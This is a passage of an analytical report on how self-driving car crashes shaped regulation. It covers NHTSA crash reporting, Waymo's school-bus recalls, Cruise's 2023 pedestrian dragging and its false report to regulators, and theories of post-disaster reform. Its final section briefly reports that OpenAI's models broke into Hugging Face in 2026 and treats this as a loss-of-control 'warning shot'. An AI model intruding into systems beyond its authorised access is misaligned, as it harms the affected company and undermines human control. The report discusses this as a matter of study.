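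In return, the bills would have benefited the industry by limiting states' power to regulate the design and performance of self-driving cars and by letting NHTSA exempt many more cars from existing safety standards. The House bill would eventually have raised the limit on exemptions from 2,500 cars a year per manufacturer to 100,000. Several Democratic senators objected to the Senate bill's safety provisions. The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate, and both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2019.

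Later attempts stalled too. According to *Motor Vehicle Safety*, an overview for Congress (Canis, 2020), the House passed a large infrastructure bill with vehicle safety provisions in July 2020, but a corresponding bill had not advanced in the Senate. New versions of the SELF DRIVE Act in 2020 and 2021 did not become law. In early 2026, a House subcommittee took up another version, which would require developers to prepare a safety case.

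Because the 2017 bills failed, self-assessments to NHTSA did not become compulsory, but the states kept more freedom to write their own rules.

### The Standing General Order

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes. It relied on its existing authority to demand information under vehicle safety law, so it needed neither an act of Congress nor a new safety standard. The order, *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), covers both automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, so it applies to a Waymo with nobody inside and to a Tesla on Autopilot.

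NHTSA served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). A company has to report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the outcome was serious enough. The 30-second window covers crashes in which the system switches off, or the driver takes over, just before impact.

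For automated driving, NHTSA lists these outcomes:

- a death
- a person taken to hospital
- a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck
- an airbag deployment
- a vehicle towed away
- property damage above a threshold

The threshold for driver assistance is higher, and a crash that only damages property does not count.

NHTSA has loosened the timetable since 2021. It first wanted a report of the most serious crashes within a day and an update within 10 days, as FleetOwner described. In 2023 it added a five-day deadline for some less serious crashes, according to Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*. There was speculation in early 2025 that the new administration would repeal the order, but Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports that NHTSA kept its basic structure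 and eased many of the duties. The amended order took effect on 16 June 2025. A NHTSA notice from May 2026 sets out the changes:

| | Before the 2025 amendment | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe crashes | One day | Five days |
| Updates when there is nothing new | Required at set intervals | Not required |
| Several companies involved in one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless the others have different information |
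| Company with no crashes that month | Files a report anyway | Files nothing |
| Minor damage involving automated driving | Reportable | Reportable only above a damage threshold |

Most of these changes are reasonable. Duplicate reports made crashes harder to count, and filing a form to state that nothing has happened is tedious. But the form was useful because it put each company on record every month. Without it, NHTSA cannot tell from the lack of a report alone whether a company had no crashes or failed to report one.

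The longer deadline is more of a loss. Five days makes no difference to annual statistics, but it can matter to an investigator who wants to see the scene or secure the car's data. Companies can still report sooner. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA the same day that the child had minor injuries, and it filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA opened an investigation. The original order would have required the formal report within a day.

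Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was built for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still sees all three, but if a company withholds them from the public, an outsider may learn that a car hit a cyclist at a certain speed but not how it happened.

The crash reports are useful for spotting patterns, and NHTSA used some of them to investigate a series of similar crashes involving Autopilot. They are much less useful for comparing companies, because the order does not require companies to report how many miles their fleets have driven, and a company with remote access to its cars' data will know about more crashes than one without it. A report also does not show that the automated system caused the crash. A company may have to file one when a human driver runs into the back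 of a stationary robotaxi.

If the order had existed in 2017, NHTSA would have known about many of the crashes Uber's cars had before Tempe, but not that Uber had cut its crews to one person or that managers seldom watched the cabin videos. The order covers the results of a company's testing, whereas the NTSB had asked NHTSA to examine how companies ran their tests, without waiting for someone to be hurt.

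### Waymo and the school buses

Some dangerous behaviour never causes a crash. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars were passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. Passing a bus without hitting anyone is at worst a near miss, which the order does not require companies to report.

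NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo on 17 October 2025 in response to "media reports", according to the agency's summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped and then drove on while a student was still crossing. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo would do so and whether it planned a recall.

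Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could set off again before the bus's lights were off or its arm was in. Waymo had finished installing new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November, before it filed the recall.

The violations continued after the fix, including incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026 that the NTSB is investigating. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was in every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

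That does not show that the update made the cars worse. Nearly a year had passed since the fix, so there had been more time for incidents, and officials and parents were presumably watching for them. NHTSA described "a large number" of incidents without publishing the total. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. If so, the cars may have improved during the year, though a citation depends on somebody seeing the violation and deciding to issue one.

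NHTSA will have to work out the rate of violations before and after the update, and whether the later violations have the same cause as the earlier ones. It faced the same difficulty judging the Autopilot recall.

Waymo acted more cautiously in two other recalls in 2026, making interim changes before it had a permanent fix. In the first, cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and every affected car had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA (2026). In the second, which Miller (2026) reported in June in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a remedy, according to NHTSA.

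A company that runs its own fleet can impose such limits quickly, but a carmaker with two million private customers would find it much harder. The limits also protect people while engineers find out whether the new software works. Austin's schools had asked for a similar limit.

### The Cybercab audit

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. Tesla had told the agency that it had certified the Cybercab as meeting every applicable federal safety standard. That certification depends heavily on which standards apply to the Cybercab, since federal standards assume in many places that a car has a driver and driver controls.

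NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the data and reasoning behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply. A manufacturer can instead ask for an exemption, which lets NHTSA set conditions beforehand. In 2025 NHTSA opened one of its exemption programmes to vehicles built in the United States, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*.

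The government was also rewriting the standards. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that in June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation. The change makes sense for a car that nobody inside is meant to drive, where a pedal might even be a hazard because a passenger could press it by mistake.

NHTSA opened its audit almost immediately after the launch, while the fleet was small. It estimated the number of vehicles at 1,000, and Tesla planned to expand gradually. But the audit concerns certification, and no federal standard covers how well the software drives. Even if Tesla satisfied NHTSA on every point about mirrors and pedals, the public would still not know whether a Cybercab reliably stops for a school bus.

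### Approval first or correction afterwards

Waymo's recalls give some support to NHTSA's preference for acting after the fact. Cars on real roads encounter floods, closed ramps and other situations that an official reading an application might never think to ask about. If approval took years, companies would also take longer to discover faults. Once a company knows about a fault, it can change every car within days or weeks.

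Yet in April 2020 the NTSB had recommended that NHTSA look at school bus operations when it examined self-assessments from companies testing automated driving. NHTSA was not evaluating the self-assessments, and in June 2026 that recommendation was still open too. A review in 2020 might well have missed the flaw in Waymo's later software, but it would at least have made each company explain how it tested its cars around school buses, five years before Austin's schools began counting violations.

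Correcting problems afterwards also depends on an agency that can notice them and act in time. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the transportation department's inspector general (DOT OIG), found weaknesses in this part of NHTSA's work. NHTSA accepted 10 of the audit's 12 recommendations in full. By then, the agency had been investigating Autopilot for almost two years, and the recall came six months later.

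Requiring approval also has weaknesses. Uber had a ban on phones, a drug-testing policy and a three-week training course, and an official who read only the written policies might have been impressed. Reviewers would need evidence that the company followed them, such as how many hours of cabin video its managers had watched in the past month. California's permits did not prevent Cruise's crash in 2023. Reviews can become a formality, and a permit may then reassure the public more than it should.

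The better choice depends on what the regulator is trying to judge. A company's readiness to test depends mostly on its people and procedures, which officials can assess in advance with little effort. If Arizona had asked Uber in the autumn of 2017 how it would keep a lone operator attentive for a whole shift, Uber would have needed an answer before it removed the second person. Pennsylvania began asking that kind of question in 2018, and developers kept testing there.

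It is harder to judge beforehand whether the software drives well enough to carry passengers without a human driver, because there is still no agreed federal test. Regulators will therefore have to rely more on reporting and recalls, and both would work better if companies also had to report serious near misses and the miles their cars drive. Until a company can show that a fix works, it should limit where or when its cars run, as Waymo did for floods and freeways.

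NHTSA has started moving towards a test for self-driving cars. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the administration was developing requirements for how these cars behave on the road. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reported that in the same month federal officials urged developers to stop their cars obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances, and called a car that could not deal safely with emergency crews "a danger to the general public". The federal regulatory agenda, published by the White House budget office (OMB), includes a plan for objective, repeatable tests of the skills a self-driving car needs, beginning with a request for public comment on how to assess them.

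## The 2023 Cruise crash and the cost of withholding facts

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

The next day, Cruise told officials and reporters about the human driver but did not mention the dragging to any of them. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 General Motors gave up on robotaxis.

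Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to find out what its staff had told officials, and an engineering firm, Exponent, to explain what the car did. It filed both firms' reports with a state regulator in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). Quinn Emanuel read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Neither firm assessed Cruise's wider safety practices.

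### Why the car drove on

The woman was crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car, which was empty, and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan hit her there at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver fled. She landed in the Cruise car's lane, and 0.78 seconds later the car hit her at 18.6 mph, having slowed by only half a mile per hour.

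Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had triggered the brakes the moment she landed. It did so about half a second later, and Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too.

Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) starts earlier in the sequence. While the woman was walking across the car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The software was also tracking her and the Nissan on paths that pointed to a collision, but Cruise had not designed it to consider that two other road users might hit each other. Koopman's criticism seems right, since a car that had slowed for a person in a crosswalk would not have needed superhuman reactions a few seconds later. When Cruise released the reports, it wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her", although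 Exponent had said only that the collision "may not have been avoidable".

The dragging is easier to judge. Exponent traced it through these steps:

1. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman, with her underneath it.
2. The software then had to work out which side of the car had taken the impact, using its tracking data from just before the collision. She was so close to the car that the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.
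3. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The software treated a side collision as less serious and told the car to pull over out of traffic.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so it looked for somewhere else.
5. It set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. Her body made a wheel slip, the software registered a malfunction, and the car came to rest with a tyre on her legs.

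Without the wheel slip, the car might have kept going for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no broken sensor and no software malfunction, so the car was behaving as Cruise had designed it to with the information it had. One of its side cameras had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

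Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. If Cruise had programmed its cars to wait for a person to check after any collision that might involve a pedestrian, a delay of a few seconds would probably have kept the car from dragging the woman.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars to clear the road quickly because San Francisco had complained for months about stalled robotaxis blocking traffic. Neither report gives the reason. If he is right, Cruise made the same kind of trade-off as Uber did with its braking delay.

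### What Cruise told people

Early news reports blamed the Cruise car alone, and a fire department statement did not mention the Nissan. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first, so it was reasonable for Cruise to want the record corrected. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege", and Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, helped choose which part of the video reporters would see. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew that night that the company's car had dragged the woman.

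At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted in the crisis team's chat channel that the car appeared to have moved with the woman under it. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed. The senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 and decided not to change the company's public statement. Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The head of communications later wrote, "We have no obligation to share anything with the press."

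With officials, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging and then answer questions. Staff described this as letting the video "speak for itself". It worked with only one audience:

| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise showed | Did they discuss the dragging? | When they received the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | No | Not reported |
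| NHTSA | A video that kept cutting out | No | That afternoon |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed; the DMV recalled a video that ended when the car first stopped | No | 13 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, played several times | Yes, because a fire official asked | Saw it that day |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides | Nothing; Cruise says it offered the video, and the commission denies it | No | 19 October |
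| Reporters | A clip that ended around the moment of impact | No | Not reported |

City officials learned the most that day, but they have no power over robotaxis in California. Two of the four Cruise employees at that meeting had never seen the full video, and one of them described the moment the car moved again as a "jolt of lightning".

The NHTSA meeting shows how the plan failed. According to the notes, Cruise's deputy general counsel beforehand called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The engineer played the video from home over a poor internet connection. He paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. A Cruise lawyer told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again, but nobody told NHTSA what it had missed.

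Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. An hour later, it filed the crash report required by the Standing General Order. The report was supposed to describe events after the crash, but it left out the dragging. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging had written the draft, and Koopman notes that the deputy general counsel and a communications director both approved it. In its ten-day update, Cruise said there was nothing new. It did not describe the dragging in a report to NHTSA until 3 November, after General Motors had pressed the company.

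Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. It argued that a company planning to hide the dragging would hardly have sent NHTSA the full video the same day or shown it to the city. That argument is good for the video but weaker for the written reports, because a poor internet connection could not have affected their contents. Interviewees also told the firm that after the DMV meeting a colleague had expressed relief that officials had not noticed the dragging.

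Ten months after the law firm's report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, announced the agreement. The agreement avoided a trial, so no court decided what any individual had intended. But because the admission went against Cruise's interest, it deserves more weight on this point than a report the company had commissioned.

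### Permits, penalties and closure

The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 16 October its officials accused Cruise of misleading them, and the consequences followed over 14 months:

- On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars in California. Cruise could still test there with a safety driver.
- By 27 October Cruise had paused driverless operations in every city. In early November it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as Fortune (2024) reported.
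- By mid-December 11 employees with some part in briefing regulators had left, Vogt had resigned, and Cruise had cut 24 percent of its workforce.
- In January 2024 it emerged that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, according to Fortune (2024).
- Later the Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise had first offered $75,000.
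- On 26 September 2024 Cruise and NHTSA signed NHTSA's *Consent Order*, with a civil penalty of $1.5 million.
- In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. Prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the agreement within three years.
- On 10 December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work.

The three fines come to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. The woman's settlement was reportedly worth $8 million to $12 million (Koopman, 2024, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*). Losing the right to carry passengers cost Cruise far more than either the fines or the settlement.

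The consent order, which applied only to Cruise and came after the company had filed false reports, also gave NHTSA information that it does not routinely get from other developers. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report how many cars it was running, how far they had driven and whether a safety driver was on board. It also had to report traffic violations, software updates, and the safety results that would lead it to expand or shrink its service.

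### What Cruise had learned from Uber

Cruise had learned some of the technical and organisational lessons of Tempe. Its software treated an unidentified object in the car's path as a possible person and braked hard, whereas Uber's had treated such objects as stationary. The car automatically alerted remote staff within seconds. General Motors told investors that Cruise had a safety management system, and Cruise had a written plan for responding to serious crashes.

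But staff abandoned the plan that night, which one employee called "too manually intensive". More than 200 people joined or left the virtual "war room", and nobody took charge of making sure every regulator heard the same facts. Vogt and the chief operating officer disbanded the crisis team less than 24 hours after the crash. Uber had also neglected some of its own rules.

The Cruise car also had no safety driver, who could have kept it still after the first impact. Koopman argues that the company removed its safety drivers too early, and cites its cars' repeated interference with emergency crews as a warning. One crash cannot prove that, but there had been real warning signs. On 17 August, a Cruise car failed to give way to a fire engine with its lights and siren on, and a passenger was hurt.

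The companies differed most in what they did the next day. Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere. Cruise had a meeting booked that morning with the DMV's director about putting more cars on the road. Its engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, but Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". Uber later let any employee ask for testing to stop, but Cruise's experience suggests that such a right achieves little if the executives who want to expand also decide whether to stop.

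### Whether candour would have saved the permits

Koopman argues that Cruise had to shut down its operations mainly because of its failure to disclose, more than the crash itself. The DMV's order only partly supports him. The DMV suspended Cruise both because its cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved and because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging, which made it harder for the DMV to judge whether the cars were safe.

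After the August collision with the fire engine, the DMV limited the number of cars Cruise could run but let it keep its permits. This is a rough comparison because the October injuries were much worse, so the DMV might have suspended Cruise even if the company had been candid from the start.

But such a suspension would probably have been shorter. By 2 November Cruise had developed software that, by its account, would have kept the car still after the first impact. The DMV could ask for tests of that software, but it also wanted to know why Cruise had not shared complete information at first, and a software update could not resolve that question. Mark Reuss, General Motors' president, said that regaining public trust would take years, according to GM Authority (2024).

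### Whether Cruise would have closed anyway

When General Motors ended the robotaxi business, it cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and did not blame the crash. It had put more than $10 billion into Cruise by then, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year by stopping.

That explanation is plausible. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in October 2022 without a scandal, because a profitable service still looked too far off. Uber had sold its self-driving division two years earlier. Robotaxis require heavy spending before they earn much, and a carmaker that owns a robotaxi company can decide to stop funding it at any time.

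But until the crash, General Motors was still paying for Cruise to expand. Cruise was preparing to launch in Los Angeles and had explored services in Nashville, Japan and Dubai. General Motors kept funding the company for 14 months after the crash. During those months, Cruise had large costs and no fares from driverless service, while Waymo kept its permits and carried passengers in San Francisco.

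General Motors might well have closed Cruise eventually because of its cost, as Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo. But by withholding the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian, Cruise lost time and trust that it needed to persuade General Motors to keep funding it, and made it harder to keep up with the competition that General Motors later cited.

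## How far accidents reform an industry

General Motors might have closed Cruise even if its car had never dragged anyone. Much of what changed after Elaine Herzberg's death in March 2018 might also have happened without it. Developers and regulators already had plans in progress when she died, and some would have gone ahead anyway.

### What the crashes caused

The case for cause and effect is best where the people who made a change said that a crash had influenced them, or where the change corrected a fault that the crash had exposed. By that test, the evidence varies a good deal:

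| Change | Under way by March 2018? | Evidence that the crashes caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's new testing rules | No, Uber had just cut its crews | Strong: Uber stopped testing the next day and then fixed the faults behind the crash |
| Pennsylvania's testing guidance | Yes, since 2016 | Good, especially for the rule on crews: task force members credited the crash |
| The industry's practice for safety drivers | Partly, since J3018 dates from 2015 | Moderate: companies chose it as their first joint subject a year after the death |
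| Two-person crews at other developers | Probably | Weak: there is no count of crews from before the crash |
| California's driverless permits | Yes | None: the state had already drafted the rules |
| Federal crash reporting | No | Weak: the order came three years later |
| The Autopilot recall | Partly, since the NTSB asked for better monitoring in 2017 | Weak for Mountain View alone: NHTSA acted after a series of other crashes |

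In the week of the Tempe crash, former officials and some safety advocates doubted that it would lead to significant new barriers. According to Safe Home Alabama's *Self-Driving Cars Keep Rolling Despite Uber Crash*, they doubted it because both parties had supported streamlining the rules since the Obama years and the Trump administration disliked restrictions. They were right about federal rules and about Arizona. Phoenix New Times reported that Governor Ducey kept his "no brakes" policy for every developer except Uber.

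Testing grew, at least in California. California DMV (2019) reported that test cars there drove themselves for about 2.05 million miles in the year to November 2018, up from about 500,000 the year before. Waymo (2019) said its own California mileage rose from 352,000 to 1.2 million, which accounts for more than half of the increase. The other developers' combined mileage grew even faster proportionally, from roughly 150,000 to 850,000. In the year to November 2025, the state's total was more than 9 million miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California* (2026).

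These figures show that the industry kept growing after the crashes, but without them it might have grown faster, with companies driving three million miles in 2018 instead of two. The earlier trend is a poor guide to what would have happened, since Brookings found that growth in California's test mileage had slowed after September 2016. Companies were also still investing billions of dollars in the technology six months after the crashes, but nobody knows how much they would have invested otherwise.

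More data of the same kind would not show how much the crashes changed safety practice. That would require a comparison group of similar developers that the crashes did not affect, and every American developer heard about Tempe within days. Comparing states might help a little, since Pennsylvania wrote new guidance and Arizona did not, but companies could move their cars between states. The two deaths were also only five days apart, so researchers cannot separate their effects by dates alone.

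### What happened to public trust

Pollsters who had asked about self-driving cars before the crashes found clearly less trust afterwards. Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) compares two samples of about 2,200 adults, the second surveyed within two weeks of Herzberg's death. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) covers drivers' fear of riding in the cars. Insurance Journal's *Americans’ Interest in Self-Driving Cars Goes in Reverse* (2018) reports a yearly index from the insurer Allianz.

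| Poll | View of self-driving cars | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | Less safe than human drivers | 36% (January 2018) | 50% (around 1 April 2018) |
| Morning Consult | Safer than human drivers | 33% | 27% |
| AAA | Too afraid to ride in one | 63% (late 2017) | 73% (April 2018) |
| Allianz | Interested in using one | 53% (2017) | 43% (2018) |

The change in Morning Consult's figures is far too large to be sampling error, since each poll had a margin of two percentage points. But the choice of starting point matters. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) gives an AAA figure of 78 percent for the beginning of 2017, so a smaller share of drivers were afraid a few weeks after the Tempe crash than in early 2017.

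The polls also cannot rule out other causes. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook users' data, broke the day before Herzberg died and may have lowered trust in technology companies generally.

Opinion shifted much more on Twitter than in the polls. Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, collected 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the crashes. The share of negative tweets about self-driving technology rose from 14 to 46 percent. However, Twitter users aren't representative of the public. A tweet that only reports a death may well count as negative, so the increase probably reflects how people were talking about the news as well as what they thought of the technology.

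The earlier Tesla death in Williston had a smaller effect, possibly because the man who died had chosen to use Autopilot, whereas Herzberg had not chosen to be involved. Fortune (2016) reported that in a poll of more than 1,500 people, interest in self-driving cars fell by about three percentage points, while awareness of them rose by about ten. The polls used different questions, so this explanation is only a guess.

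People who often saw the cars tended to blame Uber. *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019), by the local cycling and walking group Bike Pittsburgh, asked 795 people whether Herzberg's death had changed their opinion about sharing the road with self-driving cars. About 60 percent said it had not, and 37 percent said it had made them more negative. Many commented that they had lost trust in Uber and objected to how it had handled the death, but were still hopeful about the technology. The respondents chose to take part and nearly half were members of the group, so they do not represent Pittsburgh or the country.

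Trust has stayed low since. In AAA's 2019 survey, 71 percent of drivers were still afraid of self-driving cars (Transport Topics, *71% of Americans Still Leery of Self-Driving Cars*). By 2025 the figure was about six in ten (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with robotaxis declined over those years while comfort with fully automated trains rose. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 71 percent said they would not be comfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). People who had already ridden in one were much more comfortable, but that may be partly because nervous people avoid driverless cars.

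Different polls cannot be joined into one trend because their wording matters too much. Pew found in 2017 that 44 percent of Americans would ride in a driverless car, and a Brookings poll in July 2018 found only 21 percent willing. Brookings pointed out that Pew's analysis left out people who did not know or did not answer, so the crashes cannot account for the whole gap.

A good safety record has not restored trust. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) cites Waymo's own figure that its cars had 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over more than 220 million miles. Slotkin says peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions, and thinks people distrust the cars because they compare them with an idealised version of their own driving. Companies expanded while most Americans remained uneasy, so public distrust alone did not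 force the industry to slow down.

### Theories of when accidents bring reform

Political scientists have studied why some disasters lead to new laws and others do not. John Kingdon described three "streams" that usually run separately: problems that people notice, solutions that specialists have already developed, and the political mood. A law becomes likely when all three come together during a brief "policy window." A disaster can open a window by drawing attention to a problem, but it does not supply a solution.

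Congress had a bill ready, the AV START Act, when Herzberg died. Gary Peters, one of its Senate sponsors, told Morning Consult that the crashes were concerning and that Congress "must quickly pass legislation to ensure safe testing and deployment". But the bill's opponents were worried about safety too, so the crashes gave both sides a new reason to hold their positions, and the bill did not pass.

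Tay, in *Who's in the Driver's Seat?*, applied Kingdon's model to Tempe and interviewed 11 people there in 2020. Ten of them ranked safety as the most important aim of self-driving car policy. Officials tended to connect safety with innovation, arguing that testing would eventually make the roads safer, but residents did not. Tay had no data from before the crash and called the interviews suggestive. Still, they may help explain why Arizona's leaders could say they cared about safety without changing the testing rules.

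Thomas Birkland developed Kingdon's idea of a "focusing event", a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that earthquakes led to more policy learning than hurricanes, largely because an organised community of scientists and engineers kept pressing for better policy between earthquakes, while hurricanes had no comparable group. In later work on aviation security, he found that ideas from earlier disasters made it easier to act quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

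In Birkland's terms, the NTSB was the group that kept pressing for better driver monitoring, and the proposal was ready when NHTSA investigated Autopilot. But the long delay before Tesla's recall suggests that even a ready proposal can go unadopted for years if its supporters cannot require it.

Researchers who study organisations ask whether companies learn from accidents when no law forces them to. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that space launch organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that the lessons of failure lasted longer. The size of the failure and the organisation's earlier experience also affected how much it learned. Ji-Yub Kim and Anne Miner (2007) found evidence that banks learn from other banks' failures and near-failures.

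A company can learn from another company's accident only if it accepts that the accident is relevant to its own work and can find out why it happened. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* quotes a saying at the NTSB, "Anybody's accident is everybody's accident", and warns against dismissing the Williston death as an aberration. It also quotes an NTSB employee who said the data showed that the Tesla had failed to detect the truck but didn't show why. After Tempe, other developers had a detailed public report to learn from. John Krafcik may have been right when he said early on that Waymo's software would have coped, but that was not a good reason to stop looking for lessons.

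Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) gives reasons to doubt that learning of this kind is enough. The book, by a sociologist, argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Small faults in a complex system combine in unexpected ways, and tight coupling means that one fault leads to the next before anyone can intervene. At Three Mile Island, operators could not work out in time how several minor failures had combined. Perrow also argued that extra safety devices can make such a system more complex and create new ways for it to fail.

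The Tempe crash only partly fits Perrow's theory, because an attentive operator could have braked. But the conflict between Uber's braking system and Volvo's is the kind of interaction he described. The theory also suggests why driving at 25 mph was such a useful reform, as it gave both the operator and the software more time to correct a mistake.

Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven astronauts in 1986. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she found that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept the damage they saw to the rocket boosters' seals on earlier flights, because each shuttle came back. They were mostly following NASA's rules. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". It happens when warning signs recur without a disaster, an organisation is under pressure to keep to a schedule, and information is scattered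 among many people.

Uber met all three conditions. Its operators looked at their phones and usually nothing happened, managers wanted more miles, and nobody watched the cabin videos that would have revealed the pattern. Vaughan's work also suggests that a company that tightens its rules after an accident may loosen them again after a few years without another. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting damage from falling foam.

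### The argument over AI "warning shots"

People who work on AI risk use "warning shot" for a limited disaster or near miss that persuades society to act before a much worse one. Some of them thought this had happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models for developers, calling it a "wake-up call to take loss of control seriously". Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, said people had often dismissed such warnings as science fiction.

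Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was more cautious, and thought this incident might not bring regulation by itself but could add to the effect of earlier ones. This fits Birkland's findings on aviation security. Better evidence of danger might also make companies more willing to accept regulation. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he would support much stronger regulation if there were clearer evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

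Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies could regulate themselves as nuclear companies did, because each is a "hostage" to the others' mistakes. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants because they knew another accident anywhere could damage them all. They also faced a federal regulator that could shut a plant down.

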